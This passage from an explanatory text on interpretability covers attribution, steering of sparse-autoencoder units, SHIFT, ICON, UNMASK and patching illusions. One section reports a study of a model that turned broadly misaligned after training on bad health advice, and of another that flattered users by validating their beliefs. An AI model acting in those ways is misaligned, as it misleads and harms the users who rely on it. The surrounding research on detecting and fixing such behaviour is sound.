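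The control matters because any change to the activations may disturb the output a little. The researcher should choose control units at random from those that are about equally active on the same letters, and lower each by the same amount. Choosing from the whole dictionary would make the comparison too easy, because most units are inactive on any one letter and zeroing an inactive unit changes nothing.

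Plain ablation is less informative here. Setting the apology unit to zero removes its response to both the apology and the digit, so a change in m wouldn't show which of them mattered. Ablation can also miss the model's use of the digit, because other parts of a model sometimes compensate when one part stops working, and if the digit's effect is spread over ten units, zeroing one may hardly change m. Steering shows what a unit can do when someone changes its value, perhaps to one it never reaches on real text.

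Running a separate test for every unit would take too long, so researchers often estimate the effects first. This estimate, called attribution, multiplies the change in the unit's value by the slope of m:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

A single backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all the units. The estimate is good when the slope of m at the starting point is close to its average slope between the two values. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the estimate was accurate except in the earliest parts of the model, where it was too small. Averaging the slope over ten points between the two values helped.

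### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues used these estimates to repair a classifier that had learned the wrong attribute. In their method, SHIFT, people inspect the units that most affect a classifier's answers and remove those that look irrelevant to the task. The researchers tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every answer right by detecting gender.

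The researchers trained one linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M and another on those of Gemma-2-2B. They used attribution to pick out 67 units for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. After looking at the text that most activated each unit and the words it made more likely, they judged 55 of the Pythia units and 43 of the Gemma units irrelevant to profession. Many of these concerned gender. The researchers set the irrelevant units to zero, then retrained each classifier on the same biased biographies. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among these four groups.

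| Classifier | Pythia, all | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, all | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random units removed | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| Chosen units removed | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Chosen units removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

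Retraining did not bring the bias back, even though gender still predicted every answer in the training set. The retrained Pythia classifier's answers matched the person's gender 52.0% of the time, down from 87.4%; a 50% match would mean no relation. The random units are a weak control if most of them were inactive on the biographies. But the researchers also had a program choose units using the balanced data, and its choices worked no better than people's on Pythia and only slightly better on Gemma.

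Other researchers later repeated the Pythia experiment and concluded that the dataset is too easy. Ten of the 55 removed units came from the model's embeddings, which represent each token before the model takes context into account. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group, nearly as good as removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. They also deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trained an ordinary classifier on an early layer. Without an SAE, it reached 93.7% overall and 89.2% on the worst group.

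Removing these units did change the classifier's answers, so the causal result still holds. But the critique undermines the claim that this required SAEs. It also leaves open whether SHIFT would work for an attribute that no list of words can capture, such as flattery. The digit seven is an easy case because sevens are as easy to find and delete as pronouns.

SHIFT also relies on people recognising the unwanted pattern. If a unit labelled "nursing" were more active in biographies that say "she", someone reading its label would probably keep it. But removing the unit would also remove the information about nursing.

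### Finding the units worth testing

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used attribution to find units behind bad behaviour in OpenAI models. One model had become harmful in many areas after training on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of its answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt. For each unit, they estimated

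δ = −(g·d)((x − x̄)·d)

at every token of the prompt. Here x is the model's activation, x̄ is its average over many prompts, and g is the slope of the loss, which rises as the answer becomes less probable. A unit has a high δ if it is unusually active and its activity makes the answer more probable. They averaged δ over the prompt, subtracted the figure for the acceptable answer from the figure for the misaligned one, and kept the top 100 units.

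They then steered models with each unit and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. For comparison, they also tested the 100 units whose activations differed most between this model and an aligned one. More of the units chosen by attribution than of the comparison units could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true for a second model, which sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't.

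One unit ranked first in both tests. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 described the texts that most activated this unit as long political argument, but the answers produced under steering as provocative and aggressive. A label based on the top examples could fairly describe what activates the unit but omit what makes it important, so a reader would have little reason to connect the unit with bad health advice.

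In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) examine why units that look important in the data may have little effect. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method based on observed activations selected 39 units for this task. Zeroing the top-ranked unit barely changed the probability, while zeroing the 23rd-ranked unit raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. Guo, Li and Chen picked this example afterwards as an illustration.

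Their proof explains how such mismatches can arise. Suppose no passage in the sample moves the activations along some direction u. Two models could then give the same output on every passage but respond in opposite ways to an edit along u. Any correlation, count or probe computed from those passages would be identical for both models, so it couldn't predict the effect of the edit.

Across four pairs of models and SAEs, attribution correctly predicted whether zeroing a unit would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of cases where it had an effect. A linear probe was right in only 17–35%, worse than a coin toss, perhaps because it looked only at the last token and so predicted no change for units that were inactive there. A probe that looked at more tokens might do better. Still, the comparison favours attribution for deciding which units to test, and it takes little compute once someone has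 access to the model's weights.

### Graffiti, bird feeders and hands

Research on image models shows how easily a plausible shortcut can be mistaken for a proven one. In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) trained an SAE on Grounding DINO, a model that finds and names objects in pictures. They looked at the 64 detected objects that most activated each unit and found one unit that responded strongly to hands. This unit was often active when the model predicted a knife or a mobile phone, even in pictures where the object was unclear or absent. They suggest that the model sometimes uses a hand as a shortcut for the object.

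The model clearly makes some of these mistakes, but the hands unit may not cause them. People hold phones in their hands, so a unit that only detects hands would also be active when the model predicts phones. Zeroing the unit on pictures with a hand and no phone would settle this. If that removed the false predictions, and zeroing equally active units did not, the model would be using the unit. *BlueGlass* is a software framework that includes a tool for such interventions, but its evidence about the hands unit is that the unit is active when the model predicts phones.

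In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) look for shortcuts in the connections between units. They use a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what certain parts of each layer compute. Its weights give how strongly one unit connects to another in a later layer, and the researchers multiply this by how often the two are active together. To find a shortcut for a class of images, they look for units that connect strongly to the class's main unit but are seldom active on images of that class. In a model trained on ImageNet, this linked "freight car" to graffiti and "hummingbird" to bird feeders, matching associations that earlier researchers had found.

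To check the connections, Chen and colleagues took 50 classes and replaced the ten most strongly connected units in each with their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22, whereas it was 0.66 when they did the same to random units. So the strongly connected units matter as a group. The experiment doesn't test graffiti or bird feeders individually, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs don't fully capture causal relations.

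Their experiment on Waterbirds tests more directly whether the model uses the pattern. In this dataset, waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land. The researchers found which units mattered on pictures with each background. They treated the units that mattered on only one background as background units and set each to its average value.

| Units changed | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
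|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Background units | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Random highly active units | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The control is better than the one for SHIFT because it samples highly active units. This matters because changing random active units had a large effect. However, that change made the classifier more likely to call a waterbird a landbird, so the improvement from 0.48 to 0.71 is hard to explain as a general disturbance. Several random draws would make the control stronger, since one draw could be unusual.

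### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

If several attributes occur together, a probe may find all of them in a layer even if the model relies on only one. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, try to separate them without changing the model. They measure the concepts and the correct answer for a few hundred inputs or more, then divide the variance of a layer's activations so that

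shares of the concepts + share of the correct answer + unexplained share = 1

ICON first finds combinations of concepts that vary together with combinations of activations. Within each combination, it credits the concept with the largest weight with all the variance that concept can explain, and the next concept with only the variance it adds. A concept that merely accompanies a stronger one therefore gets little credit.

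The researchers tested this on skin-cancer classifiers by adding an artificial microscope-lens artefact to some photographs. For a classifier trained without the artefact, they made it increasingly common among the melanoma pictures used for the audit. The artefact's ICON share stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while a linear probe's score reached 12%. For classifiers trained with the artefact in up to 90% of melanoma pictures, the artefact's ICON share of the final output rose to 43%.

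They also audited a model that predicts binge drinking from brain scans with 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed more of the model's final output to sex than to any other concept. A new model trained on data where sex and drinking were unrelated reached only 53.3%, which suggests that the scans contained little else that predicted drinking. But because this is a different model, its result is only indirect evidence that the original relied on sex.

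In another model, which predicts a person's age from a brain scan, true age accounted for about 77% of the variance in the prediction, and 22% remained unexplained even with 30 other concepts on the list. The unexplained share measures how much the listed concepts fail to cover, which may include unlabelled patterns, but it doesn't show what is missing. Part of it may also come from listed concepts whose effect on the prediction isn't a simple weighted sum.

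Giving shared variance to the stronger concept reduces false alarms, but it can hide a real effect. If apologies with order numbers nearly always contained a 7, and a layer responded to both the order numbers and the 7s, nearly all the shared variance might go to the order numbers. Rane and colleagues describe ICON as observational and recommend following it up with targeted tests.

### Testing the whole model with edited text

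Sometimes it is enough to know whether the model relies on a pattern, without knowing which unit carries it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) test this for text classifiers. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes a short program to detect each one. The researchers keep only the patterns that are associated with an answer in each of two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o then edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer, and a second model checks the edits. Finally, the researchers measure how far the classifier's probability for the associated answer falls.

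They applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, another older language model, after training them to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, even though its odds ratio with the answer "contradiction" was 10.01, about twice that for the digit among the apologies.

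On film reviews, UNMASK tested 13 strongly associated patterns and found that BERT relied on none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words of praise are part of what makes a review positive. The edits also have to keep the review positive, so they may replace one word of praise with another and leave the classifier with just as much evidence. BERT may well depend on praise even though it doesn't depend on those particular patterns.

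An edit can change more than its target. If several of the patterns occur in the same text, UNMASK usually removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern. In a check of 100 edits, 94 preserved the correct answer. The method also misses anything that a short program can't detect, such as a style of argument.

This kind of test is a sensible first step for the apology letters, because changing a digit is easy and needs no access to the model's activations. If the output changes, the researcher can patch the unit to see whether it carries the effect. If the output never changes, the model probably doesn't use the digit for that output, though two internal effects could still cancel each other out.

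### When an intervention creates the effect

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching can change a model's output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a component's activations have two parts, u and w. The part u depends on whether the passage contains a 7, but nothing later in the model responds to it. Changing w would change the output, but w is the same for both passages. For simplicity, let the output equal w.

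| Run | u | w | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage with a 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage with a 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage with a 3, patched from the passage with a 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The researcher patches along the direction v, which points equally along u and w. The formula is

x_patched = x₃ + (v·x₇ − v·x₃)v

where x₇ and x₃ are the activations on the two passages and v = (1, 1)/√2. The two passages differ by √2 along v, so the patch adds 1 to both u and w. The output then changes as if the model used the digit, even though replacing the 3 with a 7 in the text has no effect on it. The difference in u makes the patch large, and the patch moves w.

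Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language model that had to work out which of two people a sentence was about to name. They searched for directions whose patching changes the answer and found one that seemed to encode the order of the names. It was in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They expect many such directions to exist, because the step that follows these activations ignores a large number of directions. But they also found a direction elsewhere in the model that further tests confirmed, so they don't reject patching in general.

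In 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed the search method, replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

The algebra in the example holds whichever side is right about the word "illusion". How often the problem occurs in an audit probably depends on the method used to find the direction. A search that rewards changes in the output can raise its score by including w. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, and including a direction along which they don't vary does little to improve the reconstruction. The apology unit is therefore less at risk than a direction chosen for its effect on the output, though a strong steering edit could still push the model into states it never reaches on real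 text.

The researcher can check for the problem by patching the component's whole activation instead of one direction. In the example, this sets u to 2 and w to 0, and the output stays at 0. If patching the direction has a large effect but patching the whole component has none, she should be suspicious, although two real effects that cancel would give the same result. She should also compare the patch with editing the digit in the letter. If the edit moves the output by 0.30 and patching the unit moves it by 0.10 in the same direction, she has good evidence that the model uses the digit through that unit. If only the patch has an effect, she has shown that the unit can influence the output, but not that the 7 does so in ordinary letters.
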